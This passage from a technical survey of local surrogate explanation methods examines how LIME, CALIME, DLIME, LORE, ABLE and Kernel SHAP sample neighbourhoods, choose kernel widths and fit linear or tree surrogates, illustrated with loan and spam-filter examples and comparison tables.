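Steps 1 and 2 do not use x. A 22-year-old and a 58-year-old would get the same artificial applicants, and only the codes and weights would differ. Very few of these applicants are close to the instance. LIME usually draws 5,000 examples, and with ten numerical features, each has about one chance in a million of falling in the same range as the instance for every feature.

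The weights do little to correct this. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as √(0.75d), where d is the number of features. An example that falls in a different range from the instance on every feature then has a weight of exp(−2/3), or 0.51. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) gives the default as 0.75√d, which would make the weight 0.41 in the same formula. With either width, the least similar examples count for at least two fifths as much as the most similar ones, so the default neighbourhood is hardly local.

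The ranges also distort closeness. If the cuts for age are at 25, 40 and 60, a 25-year-old falls in the same range as an 18-year-old but a different one from a 26-year-old.

An experiment in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that LIME can select the wrong features when it samples too widely around the instance. The experiment used synthetic data with eight features, divided into regions where different features mattered, and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region. LIME did not always select the features that mattered locally, and in one region it kept selecting a feature that only separated the regions from each other. With a sampling range one tenth the size, LIME dropped that feature and selected the ones that mattered locally. This result comes from one region of an artificial dataset, but the true answer was known, which is rare with a real classifier.

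Reducing the kernel width is a risky remedy. Garreau and von Luxburg show that all the surrogate's weights shrink to zero as the width does, and that a weight can change sign along the way. They therefore recommend large widths and consider the default satisfactory. A large width makes the explanation steadier but less local.

### Keeping the examples plausible

Drawing each feature separately also destroys any correlation between features. Cinquini and Guidotti (2022), in *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, give the example of a 24-year-old with a high-school education, an income of 800 and a 20-hour working week, who is refused a loan. LIME might generate a neighbour who is also 24 and works 20 hours but has a doctorate. Few such people exist, so the bank's classifier was probably trained on hardly any of them, and its output for this neighbour may be little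 better than a guess. The surrogate would still use that output to estimate the effect of education, and might report low education as the main reason for the refusal.

Cinquini and Guidotti's method, CALIME, learns from a reference dataset which features influence which others. To generate an example, it changes only features that none of the others influence, then recalculates the features that depend on them. If it changes a person's age, for instance, it also updates their level of education to match. To find these influences, CALIME must assume that the features have no hidden common causes, and Cinquini and Guidotti tested it only on numerical features.

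*DLIME* (Zafar and Khan, 2019) fits the surrogate to training records instead of artificial examples. It groups the records into clusters, finds the cluster that contains the record nearest to x, and uses all the records in that cluster. The procedure is deterministic, so ten runs on the same patient gave identical explanations. For LIME, the average Jaccard distance between runs (1 minus the Jaccard index) ranged from 9% to 58% on three medical datasets.

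Perfect repeatability does not ensure that the examples are close to x. Zafar and Khan used two clusters for each dataset, so a "local" cluster could contain half of all patients. Their hepatitis data had about 20 features but only 80 usable records. Of these, 64 were for training, so the two clusters would average 32 records each. DLIME also needs the training records, which an outsider usually lacks.

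Plausible examples make the surrogate describe b on the kinds of cases b will classify in practice, but they make correlated features harder to separate. An unlikely example, such as the 22-year-old with a long employment record, can be useful because it may be the only kind that separates two such features.

### A genetic search on both sides of the boundary

LORE uses the black box's answers to decide which examples to make. It runs a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly alters a population of candidates and keeps the best, once for examples that get the same decision as x and once for examples that get the other decision. The two runs score a candidate z as follows:

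- **Same decision:** fitness₌(z) = I[b(z) = b(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − I[z = x]
- **Other decision:** fitness≠(z) = I[b(z) ≠ b(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − I[z = x]

I[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The distance d runs from 0 to 1 and combines the mismatches in categorical features, such as job, with the scaled differences in numerical ones.

If x is the refused applicant, then in the first run an artificial applicant at distance 0.1 who is also refused scores 1 + 0.9 − 0 = 1.9, while one at the same distance who gets the loan scores 0.9. An exact copy of x scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the last term keeps the population from filling up with copies. In the second run, the copy scores 0, and an applicant at distance 0.3 who gets the loan scores 1.7.

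Each run goes through these steps:

1. Start with 500 copies of x.
2. Select the candidates with the highest fitness.
3. Cross some of them, with probability 0.5, by exchanging the values of two randomly chosen features between two candidates.
4. Mutate some of them, with probability 0.2, by replacing feature values with random ones that follow the feature's distribution in real data.
5. Put the new candidates to b, compute their fitness and return to step 2, until ten generations have passed.

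The two sets of 500 together form Z, whose 1,000 examples are split about evenly between the decisions if the search succeeds. Guidotti and colleagues chose these defaults using a German credit dataset, on which fitness levelled off after about ten generations. A larger population raised the hit rate but not fidelity, and 1,000 was a reasonable compromise between hit rate and running time. Because b must classify the new candidates in every generation, producing 1,000 examples can take up to about 10,000 queries.

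In the run for the other decision, the highest-scoring examples lie just across the boundary, where it comes nearest to x, while in the run for the same decision they lie right beside x, wherever the boundary is. If x is far from the boundary, the fitness functions therefore give the highest scores to two separate clusters with a gap between them, and a decision tree could place its threshold anywhere in the gap without misclassifying an example. Mutation probably scatters some examples into the gap, and in a two-feature illustration by Guidotti and colleagues the examples were denser around the boundary than random ones. But the formulas don't give an example a higher score for lying near the boundary on x's side.

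Guidotti and colleagues compared the genetic search with four simpler ways of making Z, and averaged the results over three datasets and three types of black box. The last column of the table shows how often b gave the other decision in cases where the surrogate's counterfactual rules predicted it would.

| How Z was made | Hit | Fidelity | Agreement on counterfactual cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search (LORE) | .962 | .993 | .588 |
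| The 100 nearest real records | .924 | .855 | .349 |
| Nearest records plus random examples | .946 | .904 | .494 |
| The same, reduced to a selected subset | .916 | .869 | .501 |
| The same, with the rarer decision oversampled | .968 | .965 | .491 |

Real records alone did worst on fidelity and on the counterfactual cases. The genetic search had the highest fidelity, but random oversampling, which repeats examples of the rarer decision until the two are balanced, had a slightly higher hit rate. Oversampling raised fidelity from .904 to .965 without new queries, so balance, rather than the search, may account for much of LORE's advantage over plain random examples. The fidelity scores are also hard to compare because each method was measured on its own Z. The genetic search had a clearer lead on the counterfactual cases, although b's decision still differed from the surrogate's on about four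 in ten of them.

### The instance or the boundary as the centre

All the methods so far start from x or the data around it. Laugel and colleagues argue that the neighbourhood should instead be centred on the part of the decision boundary relevant to x. They think a better kernel width or sampling distribution does not solve the problem if the neighbourhood is still centred on x.

Suppose a bank scores income and savings from 0 to 10 and grants a loan if income is above 7 or savings are above 8. An applicant with an income of 1 and savings of 5 is refused. The nearest point of the boundary is at an income of 1 and savings of 8, three units away, while the income threshold is six units away. Three neighbourhoods give three different surrogates:

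- **Within two units of the applicant.** The bank refuses everyone, so a surrogate that always answers "deny" has perfect fidelity and explains nothing.
- **Over the whole range of both scores.** Income alone qualifies 30% of the applicants, and savings qualify another 14%. A linear surrogate fitted to these decisions gives income about one and a half times the weight of savings, although savings are the shorter way to a loan for this applicant.
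- **Within one unit of the nearest boundary point.** The bank grants the loan to applicants with savings above 8 and refuses the rest. Income makes no difference, and the surrogate finds the savings threshold.

The main argument for sampling near the boundary is that b may give every example close to x the same decision, which leaves the surrogate nothing to learn. Widening the neighbourhood until the other decision appears lets features that matter in general hide the ones that matter near x. *ABLE* adds that when nearly all the examples lie on one side, many different surrogates fit them equally well, and the chosen one's boundary may be far from b's. To find the boundary, Laugel and colleagues use Growing Spheres, an algorithm that searches further and further from x until it finds an example with a different decision. They then sample around that example.

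The argument for choosing examples around x is that the question was about x. Ribeiro and colleagues require an explanation to match how the model behaves in the vicinity of the instance, and an applicant with savings of 8 is a different applicant. A surrogate fitted three units away might not reproduce the decision on x. If b returns probabilities, examples close to x may also be informative after all, for instance by showing a slight fall in the probability of refusal as income rises.

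"Nearest" also depends on how the features are scaled. If the bank had scored savings from 0 to 100, the savings threshold would be 30 units away and the income threshold still six, so the income threshold would become the nearer one. Neither scale measures whether this applicant could more easily save money or find a better job.

The two centres suit different questions. Someone who wants to know why the probability of refusal is 0.97 rather than 0.90 needs examples around x. A refused applicant usually wants to know what separates the application from a successful one, so the examples have to include the boundary.

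### Pairs that bracket the boundary

USLIME takes a step towards the boundary by generating many examples around x and keeping those on which b is least certain, provided they are not too far away. *ABLE* doesn't wait for random examples to land near the boundary. It sends each one there with an adversarial attack, a search for the smallest change to an input that alters the classifier's decision:

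1. Add random noise to x to make 150 starting points, all within a radius of 0.2 once the features are on a common scale.
2. Attack each starting point until b's decision changes. The result, A, lies just across the boundary.
3. Attack A until the decision changes back. The result, A′, lies just inside the original side.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the 150 pairs.

In the example above, a starting point with savings of 5.1 might lead to an A with savings of 8.02 and an A′ with savings of 7.99. Each pair tightly limits where the surrogate's boundary can lie at that spot, and using 150 slightly different starting points spreads the pairs along the boundary. With more than two classes, step 3 must search for a point in the original class, because an unrestricted search could end in a third class.

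The paper tests four kinds of attack. Three use the classifier's gradients, which requires access to its internals, so they don't apply to a black box in the strict sense. The fourth, HopSkipJump, uses only queries. The paper compares ABLE with LIME, GLIME, USLIME and CALIME on six datasets and three types of neural network, 18 combinations in all. It measures fidelity by R², which is 1 when the surrogate reproduces b's probabilities exactly, and stability by the Jaccard index of the top five features before and after a small change to x. The table shows the averages.

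| Method | Fidelity | Stability | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABLE with the gradient attack PGD | .906 | .915 | 1.4–3.8 |
| ABLE with HopSkipJump | .831 | .901 | 2.1–4.1 |
| LIME | .502 | .878 | 0.1–0.2 |
| GLIME | .502 | .903 | 0.2 |
| USLIME | .516 | .880 | 0.1–0.4 |
| CALIME | .612 | .435 | 52–65 |

Some version of ABLE had the highest fidelity in 16 of the 18 combinations, and the best stability in 12, including four ties. These counts use the best of ABLE's four versions each time. With HopSkipJump alone, which needs no access to the classifier's internals, ABLE beat all four rivals on fidelity in 12 combinations and was best or tied on stability in only 6. Most of its losses on fidelity came with TabNet, one of the three types of network. Without that access, ABLE therefore keeps most of its advantage in fidelity but loses its advantage in stability.

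GLIME was somewhat more stable than LIME but had the same average fidelity, so the large gains that Tan and colleagues found on photographs did not appear on these tabular datasets. CALIME had the best fidelity of the four rivals but by far the worst stability, whereas Cinquini and Guidotti had found it more stable than LIME. Its stability was just as poor on the breast-cancer data, where every feature is numerical, so its restriction to numerical features doesn't explain the difference.

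The test does not show whether the examples should be centred on x or on the boundary. It scored each method on examples from that method's own neighbourhood, and ABLE's lay within a radius of 0.2 of x, where b's behaviour may be easier to imitate than across LIME's much wider range. The two methods also use different types of surrogate. A cleaner comparison would fit the same kind of surrogate around x and around the boundary and score both on the same examples.

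## Fitting a linear surrogate and reading its weights

LIME uses the perturbed examples, the black box's answers and the proximity weights to fit a linear surrogate. It then presents the surrogate's feature weights, which are separate from the proximity weights, as the explanation. The user reads each feature's weight as that feature's influence on the decision.

### The objective and the algorithm

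Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation as the surrogate c that minimises

Σ π(z) · (b(z) − c(z))² + Ω(c)

The sum runs over the perturbed examples z. For each one, b(z) is the black box's probability for the class in question, c(z) is the surrogate's value, and π(z) is the proximity weight. Squaring the errors gives large ones disproportionate weight. The last term, Ω(c), penalises complexity. LIME sets it to zero if c has at most K non-zero feature weights and to infinity otherwise, which makes K a hard limit.

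A linear surrogate has the form c(z) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + β_d z_d, where z₁ to z_d are the digits of the example's binary code. The intercept β₀ is the surrogate's value when every digit is 0. Since the code of x is all ones, the surrogate's value at x is the intercept plus all the feature weights β₁ to β_d.

After drawing the perturbed examples, querying b and computing the proximity weights, LIME fits the surrogate in two steps:

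1. Choose K features with the Lasso.
2. Fit a surrogate with only those K features by weighted least squares, and report their weights.

These steps approximate the true minimum, which would take too much computation to find. Choosing the best 10 words out of 100 would mean comparing about 17 trillion combinations. The Lasso is a regression that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute feature weights. A heavy penalty sets all the weights to zero, and LIME relaxes it until K features have nonzero weights. The Lasso also shrinks the weights of the features it keeps, so LIME estimates them again in the second step without that penalty.

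Ribeiro and colleagues applied this method to a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and is right on 94% of held-out posts. For one post, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appears in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those are labeled "Atheism". The weights showed that the classifier relied on a coincidental pattern in the dataset, which was not apparent from its accuracy.

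### A text with two key words

Suppose a spam filter b receives a message containing the words "free" and "prize". The filter gives a spam probability of 0.9 with both words, 0.3 with either one alone and 0.1 with neither, and the other words make no difference. LIME draws one example for each of the four combinations. The full message has proximity weight 1, and each deletion multiplies the weight by w, so the two messages missing one of these words have weight w and the message missing both has weight w².

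The two words play the same role, so they get the same feature weight. Weighted least squares gives

β = (0.6 + 0.2w) / (1 + w)

Adding "prize" to a message that already contains "free" raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.9, an effect of 0.6. When "free" is absent, adding "prize" raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.2. The feature weight is an average of these two effects, with the second counted w times as much as the first.

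| | w = 1 | w = ½ | w close to 0 | Black box b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature weight of each word | 0.40 | 0.467 | 0.60 | |
| Value with both words (x) | 0.80 | 0.856 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Value with one word | 0.40 | 0.389 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Value with neither word | 0.00 | −0.078 | −0.30 | 0.10 |

With w = 1, all four messages count equally, and the weight of 0.40 is the average of 0.2 and 0.6. No single deletion changes the filter's probability by 0.40. As w approaches 0, the weight approaches 0.60, the drop in probability when one word is deleted from the actual message. The surrogate's value at x also rises from 0.80 to the correct 0.90. But the surrogate fits worse further from x, where it now gives the message with neither word a probability of −0.30.

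The linear form hides the interaction between the words. The filter's probability is 0.1, plus 0.2 if "free" is present, plus 0.2 if "prize" is present, plus another 0.4 if both are. The surrogate has no term for both words being present, so the 0.4 goes into their separate weights. With w = 1, each weight includes half of it. With w close to 0, each includes all of it, and the two weights add up to 1.20, although removing both words lowers the probability by only 0.80.

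A second filter might add 0.4 for each word, giving 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0. With w = 1, it would get the same surrogate as the first. A user who reads "free +0.40, prize +0.40" cannot tell whether the words work separately or reinforce each other.

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) shows that LIME without a penalty gives the Banzhaf value when the kernel is very wide. The Banzhaf value comes from game theory and is the average change a feature makes over all combinations of the other features. When the kernel is very narrow, LIME gives the leave-one-out value, which is the change from removing that feature alone. This second result holds only as the width w approaches 0. If w were exactly 0, only x itself would count, and infinitely many linear surrogates pass through a single point. When w is slightly above 0, the tiny proximity weights on the messages with one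 word missing determine which surrogate LIME returns.

### What the weights become with many examples

The feature weights vary from run to run because LIME draws its examples at random. For tables, Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the weights settle around fixed values as the number of examples grows, and gave a formula for those values. It assumes that b is bounded, that x lies within the range of the data, and that LIME uses its default sampling and proximity weights but no penalty and no selection of features. With p ranges per feature, d features and kernel width ν, the weight of feature j is

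βⱼ = q⁻ᵈ · [p²q² · E(π zⱼ b) − pq · E(π b)] / (pq − 1)

Here E is the average over all possible perturbed examples, and q = 1/p + (1 − 1/p) · e^(−1/(2ν²)). Each feature that leaves the range of x multiplies an example's proximity weight by e^(−1/(2ν²)), and q is the average factor that one feature contributes.

The formula reduces to something much simpler:

1. LIME draws the features independently and their factors multiply, so the average proximity weight is qᵈ. Examples in which feature j stays in the range of x contribute qᵈ⁻¹/p of this, a share of m = 1/(pq).
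2. Let A be the weighted average of b over all examples, A₁ the weighted average over those in which j stays in the range of x, and A₀ the weighted average over the rest. Then E(π b) = qᵈA and E(π zⱼ b) = qᵈ⁻¹A₁/p, and the formula becomes βⱼ = (A₁ − A)/(1 − m).
3. Since A = mA₁ + (1 − m)A₀, the difference A₁ − A equals (1 − m)(A₁ − A₀). Therefore **βⱼ = A₁ − A₀**.

The weight of a feature is the weighted average output of b when the feature stays in the same range as in x, minus the weighted average output when it does not. The same rule applies to the spam example, with presence and absence in place of ranges.

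The theorem's guarantee requires far more examples than LIME draws, over 10¹⁶ with ten features and four ranges. But in the paper's experiments, 5,000 examples were enough for the average weights to match the formula closely with both 10 and 20 features, so the theorem's bound seems very loose.

**Unused features get a weight of zero.** If b does not use feature j, moving j out of its range does not change b's output, so A₁ equals A₀. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this on wine data with a model that did not use the last six features, whose weights were zero apart from sampling noise. The proof relies on sampling the features independently. A method that preserves correlations, such as CALIME, changes several features together, so the surrogate can attribute some of a used feature's effect to an unused one.

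The guarantee also covers only features that b ignores everywhere, including far from x. Suppose a bank grants loans only to applicants in the top quarter for both income and savings. Applicant x is in the top quarter for income but the bottom quarter for savings, and near x the bank refuses everyone. If all examples count equally, income still gets a weight of +0.25 towards "grant", because a quarter of the examples in the top income range get loans and none of the others do. Savings, the only obstacle for this applicant, gets −0.08. At the default kernel width the weights are +0.23 and −0.11, so income still has the larger weight.

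Garreau and von Luxburg found the same pattern with a decision tree fitted to a function with a single bump. Points far from the bump but close to it on one feature still got a large weight for that feature. They consider this undesirable because the function is flat around those points. Likewise, the +0.25 isn't a reason for this refusal, though it is arguably true of applicants in general.

All instances in the same ranges get the same explanation, because the formula uses only the ranges that x falls in. For example, a 22-year-old whom the bank refuses and a 24-year-old whom it accepts get the same weights if all their features fall in the same ranges. The explanation can change abruptly when one feature crosses a cut.

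If b is a sum of models, the surrogate's weights for b are the sums of the weights for those models. A random forest averages many trees, so its weights are the averages of the weights for its trees. This additivity also means that small changes in b cause only small changes in the weights.

In this setting, limiting the surrogate to K features only shortens the list of features. The digits are uncorrelated, so with enough examples, dropping one feature does not change the weights of the others.

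### How the number of ranges changes the weight

A simple test is the one-feature model b(x) = x, whose slope is 1 everywhere. Suppose the data are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the instance to explain is x = 1.

With four ranges, the cuts are at −5, 0 and 5, and the average outputs in the ranges are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The instance falls in the third range. The average of the other three is −0.83, so the feature weight is 2.5 − (−0.83) = 3.33. With five ranges, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The instance is now in the middle range, and the others also average 0, so the weight is 0 and the feature drops out of the explanation even though it completely determines the output.

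With six ranges the weight is 2.00, with seven it is 0 again, and with ten it is 1.11. Proximity weights make no difference because they are the same for every range except the one containing x. Garreau and von Luxburg observed the effect in a linear model with ten features, where changing from four ranges to five brought all ten weights close to zero. The default of four ranges avoids the cancellation for evenly spread data because it has no middle range. With skewed data, the average of a range can still equal the average of the others.

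With x = −1 and four ranges, the instance falls in the second range, and the weight is −2.5 − 0.83 = −3.33. The slope at −1 is the same as at 1, yet the weight has the opposite sign. A negative weight means that the output is lower in this range than in the other ranges on average, not that increasing the feature would lower the output. In a loan application, an applicant who sees a weight of −0.2 for "income between 20,000 and 30,000" cannot tell from it whether a slightly higher income would help.

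The surrogate's value at x = 1 is also off. With four ranges it is 2.5, the average of the range, while b(1) is 1. Narrower ranges bring both the value and the feature weight closer to 1, but they make the explanation more sensitive to the exact position of x and leave fewer examples in each range.

### How the kernel width changes the weight

According to a corollary in the same paper, the weight for a linear model is the model's coefficient times the difference between the average of the range x is in and the average of the other ranges, so the kernel width should have no effect. This seems to contradict the paper's claim, mentioned earlier, that all the weights shrink to zero with the width. A plot for a model of the wine data also shows the weights shrinking this way. For b(x) = x with four ranges, the corollary gives a weight of 3.33 at every width, while the claim implies a weight near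 0 at very small widths.

The following derivation, which is not in the paper, reconciles the two. The corollary is right when there is no penalty. As ν shrinks, the bracket in the large-sample formula and its divisor, pq − 1, both go to zero, but their ratio stays finite. In the limit, this leaves the average of b in the ranges of x minus its average when only feature j leaves its range. This difference is the tabular counterpart of leave-one-out, and it is usually not zero.

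The experiments, however, used LIME's default ridge regression. A ridge penalty adds λ times the sum of the squared feature weights to the objective, and λ is 1 by default. For a single feature and an unpenalised intercept, the penalised weight is

(A₁ − A₀) · S / (S + λ)

where S measures how much proximity weight is available for comparing the two groups of examples. With 5,000 examples and four ranges, about 1,250 fall in the range of x and 3,750 outside it. If u = e^(−1/(2ν²)) is the proximity weight of an outside example, then S = 1,250 · 3,750u / (1,250 + 3,750u). As u goes to zero, so does S, and the penalty takes over.

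| Kernel width ν | Proximity weight u outside the range | Feature weight without penalty | Feature weight with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 (default for one feature) | 0.51 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.14 | 3.33 | 3.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.0003 | 3.33 | 1.86 |
| 0.20 | 0.000004 | 3.33 | 0.05 |

The penalty starts to dominate the fit at a larger width when there are more features, because nearly every example differs from x in several of them. With ten features and ν = 0.5, the proximity weights of all 5,000 examples add up to only about 0.14 on average, far less than the penalty constant of 1. At the default width of 2.74, they add up to about 3,000. This fits Garreau and von Luxburg's remark that ridge and ordinary least squares are practically indistinguishable at large widths and that the penalty matters at small ones.

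Tan and colleagues found the same thing with photographs. At widths of 0.25 and 0.5, LIME's surrogate was almost constant, with an R² near zero. Removing the penalty made the explanations only slightly more stable. So a near-zero feature weight from a narrow kernel may reflect the penalty, but removing the penalty doesn't make up for the lack of examples.

For nonlinear models, the width matters even without a penalty. Suppose a review contains "not" and "bad", and a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.6 with both words, 0.3 with only "bad", 0.2 with only "not" and 0.7 with neither. Adding "not" raises the probability by 0.3 if "bad" is present and lowers it by 0.5 otherwise. The feature weight of "not" is −0.10 with w = 1, +0.03 with w = ½, and approaches +0.30 as w approaches 0. All three weights describe the same classifier correctly, but they average over different texts.

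Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, found a sign change of this kind in practice. In one text, the weight of the word "came" was negative at a kernel width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The default width, 0.25, is close to where the sign changes.

An earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), shows that even for a linear model, a feature's weight can vanish at some widths if LIME computes proximity from the actual values instead of the binary codes. In this simplified version of LIME, each feature's weight is proportional to the model's slope for that feature, but the constant of proportionality differs between features and depends on the width. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, whose two slopes are equally steep, the weights were about 11.4 and −4.1 at ν = 1, and at ν = 0.53 the second weight vanished while the first did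 not. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading much into the size of the weights.

*OptiLIME* (2020) measured the trade-off between fit and stability when choosing a width. On a toy dataset with one variable, the surrogate's fit got worse as the width grew, but its stability improved. The fit got worse because a straight line usually fits a smooth curve less closely over a longer distance.

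### Kernel SHAP

If the proximity weights influence the explanation this much, one would like a reason for choosing them. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derive them from properties that the explanation should have. Their method, Kernel SHAP, keeps LIME's linear surrogate and squared error, drops the penalty, and gives an example with k of its d features present the weight

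π(z) = (d − 1) / [(d choose k) · k · (d − k)]

"d choose k" is the number of ways to pick k features out of d. The formula divides by zero when k = 0 or k = d, which Lundberg and Lee treat as an infinite weight. The surrogate must therefore match b exactly on x and on the example with every feature removed. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) writes this as two explicit constraints. The intercept equals b's output with every feature removed, and the intercept plus all the feature weights, which are the features' contributions, equals b(x).

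The resulting feature weights are Shapley values, another quantity from game theory. Calculating them directly means adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each feature changes the classifier's output when it is added. In the spam example, "prize" adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its weight is 0.40. The other feature's weight is also 0.40, and adding both to the intercept of 0.10 gives 0.90, as required.

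With two words, these weights equal LIME's for w = 1, and only the intercept differs. With three words, the weights differ too, for example when b returns 1 if three particular words are all present and 0 otherwise.

| Method, without a penalty | Weight of each word | Sum of the three weights |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, all eight combinations counting equally | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| LIME, kernel width close to 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
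| Kernel SHAP | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The difference in b's output between all three words and none is 1, and only Kernel SHAP's weights add up to exactly that. Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive feature weights with three properties: the surrogate matches b at x, absent features get no credit, and a feature's weight never falls if b changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of the other features. LIME with its usual proximity weights violates the first property, the third, or both.

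An earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), compared this kernel with LIME's exponential one and found that the choice of kernel substantially changed how non-linear effects were divided among the features. It also found that the regression estimated Shapley values much more accurately than averaging over sampled feature orderings, both for a dense decision tree on 10 features and for a tree that used only 3 of 100 features. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) derives several other known measures of feature importance from the same regression by changing the proximity weights and leaving out the penalty.

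These properties do not make the surrogate more faithful around x. Kernel SHAP's weights are symmetric, so they are not really proximity weights. In a text of 20 words, an example with one word missing and an example with only one word left both have a weight of 0.05, while an example with ten words left has a weight of about 0.000001. In the spam example, Kernel SHAP's surrogate gives the one-word messages a probability of 0.50, which is further from the true 0.30 than LIME's value at any of the three settings in the earlier table. It also hides the interaction just as completely, since the filter that adds 0.4 for each word gets the same two feature weights.

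Kernel SHAP avoids the artefacts of the ranges because it compares actual values. For a linear model with independent features, the weight of a feature is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. In the example b(x) = x, this gives 1 at x = 1 and −1 at x = −1. The weight at x = −1 is negative even though the slope is positive, because the weight is still a comparison with an average.

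### The same theory for text and images

The difference A₁ − A₀ applies exactly only if LIME samples the features independently and each proximity weight is a product of one factor per feature. Neither condition holds for text. LIME draws the number of deletions first, so the presence of one word makes the presence of another more likely. Its proximity weights depend on the cosine distance, so they aren't products over words. The formula that Mardaoui and Garreau derive therefore has an extra term for the other words. With a wide kernel and a long text, a word's weight in the surrogate is roughly proportional to the difference between the average of b when that word is present and the typical average when some other word is present.

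They test this on a model that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". In a review with 35 different words, including all three, LIME gave those three clearly positive weights and the rest almost none. For a wide kernel and a long text, their approximations give weights of about 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the other two. Leave-one-out would give all three words zero, because deleting any one of them leaves the output at 1. A narrow kernel can thus miss every word that matters when the text contains more than one sufficient reason for the decision.

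When the classifier is a linear model of text, a word's weight in the surrogate is about 1.36 times its coefficient in the classifier times its TF-IDF value, which is high for words that are frequent in the text but rare in other texts. The derivation assumes a very wide kernel, but the result matched experiments at the default width.

For images, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) shows that with a wide kernel, the weight of a patch is twice the difference between the average of b when the patch is visible and the overall average. Since each patch is visible half of the time, this is again A₁ − A₀. If b is a detector that returns 1 when it finds a certain shape, a patch that contains the whole shape gets a weight of 1. If the shape extends over p patches, each gets about 1/2^(p−1), so five patches get about 0.06 each. Even a sliver of the shape in a second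 patch halves the weight of the first. The way the segmentation algorithm divides the image can therefore make an important object look unimportant.

For a linear model of images, the surrogate's weight for a patch is the sum, over the patch's pixels, of each pixel's coefficient times the difference between its original value and its fill value. This weight does not depend on the kernel width, which is also true for tables. A patch that resembles its fill gets a weight near zero, even if the model's coefficients there are large.

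Garreau and Mardaoui used this formula to connect LIME with integrated gradients, a method that averages the slopes of b along a straight path between the filled picture and the original. They summed the integrated gradients within each patch and compared the top five patches with LIME's top five. The two sets had an average Jaccard index of 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer on small pictures, but 0.35 for Inception v3 on photographs, where chance would give about 0.05. Integrated gradients needed 20 evaluations, compared with LIME's 1,000 queries, but the method requires access to the network's slopes.

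## Fitting a decision tree and reading its rules

Unlike a linear surrogate, a decision tree can show that the spam filter marks a message as spam only when "free" and "prize" are both present, because each path through the tree combines several conditions. LORE therefore fits a tree to the neighbourhood Z that its genetic search produced. From the tree it takes a rule for the decision on x and one or more counterfactual rules for the opposite decision.

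### Growing the tree

Every example in Z has the label b gave it, such as "grant" or "deny". LORE weights all the examples equally at this stage, regardless of proximity. It grows the tree with a version of C4.5, a standard algorithm that starts with all the examples in one group and looks for the test that best separates the labels. C4.5 measures how mixed a group is by its entropy, which is 1 bit for an even mixture of two labels and 0 for a group with only one label.

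Suppose Z contains 500 refusals and 500 approvals. The test "is age at most 25?" puts 400 refusals and 100 approvals into one group, and 100 refusals and 400 approvals into the other. This lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, a gain of 0.28 bits. C4.5 compares this gain with those of other tests, correcting for tests that create many small groups. It applies the best test and repeats the search within each group. When a group is pure or not worth dividing further, C4.5 makes it a leaf with the majority label.

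Guidotti and colleagues then derive the explanation in four steps:

1. Follow x from the top of the tree to its leaf and collect the conditions on the way. These conditions and the leaf's label form the rule.
2. List every path that ends in the opposite decision.
3. For each of these paths, count the conditions that x violates.
4. Keep the paths with the lowest count, including ties, as counterfactual rules.

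Unlike in LIME, the user doesn't have to choose the number of features. On German credit data, the trees had an average depth of 4.3, and the rules had an average of 2.2 conditions. The counterfactual rules required 1.8 changes on average.

### The loan tree

In the paper's worked example, the bank refuses a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The applicant's path through the tree gives the rule "if age is at most 25, the job is clerk and income is at most 900, then deny". Four other paths lead to approval.

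| Path to "grant" | Conditions the applicant violates | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Age at most 25, clerk, income above 900 | Income | 1 |
| Age above 17 and at most 25, other job | Job | 1 |
| Age above 25, income at most 1,500, other job | Age, job | 2 |
| Age above 25, income above 1,500 | Age, income | 2 |

LORE keeps the two paths with one violation. The paper prints "deny" as the outcome of both, but this must be a misprint for "grant", since LORE selected paths that end in approval. *Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2022) prints "grant" for a nearly identical tree.

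LORE also turns each counterfactual rule into a concrete case by changing only the violated features, each as little as possible. One case is a 22-year-old clerk with an income just above 900, and the other is a 22-year-old with an income of 800 and a different job. The number of violations is a crude measure of effort, because an income rise of just over 100 would count the same as a tenfold rise or a change of job.

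The unchanged conditions of a counterfactual rule also matter. A 26-year-old clerk with an income of 901 fits none of the four paths, so the tree predicts refusal. The advice to earn more than 900 therefore stops applying when the applicant turns 26, after which a clerk needs more than 1,500. The full rule includes the age limit, but a summary that mentions only the change in income does not.

The rule for the refusal has the opposite problem, because its condition on age is unnecessary. None of the four paths leads to acceptance for a clerk with an income of 900 or less, whatever their age, so "clerk with an income of at most 900" is enough for refusal. Age is in the rule only because the path passes through a test of age, but a reader could easily conclude that the applicant's youth counted against them.

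Guidotti and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that the conditions on a path need not be minimal, but leave them as they are because the rules are already short. *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023) describes the rules of LORE and EXPLAN, another tree-based method, as often overcomplicated, and attributes this to the greedy way trees grow. One could remove unnecessary conditions without querying b by dropping each in turn and checking whether the remaining ones still lead only to refusals.

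### What rules and weights leave out

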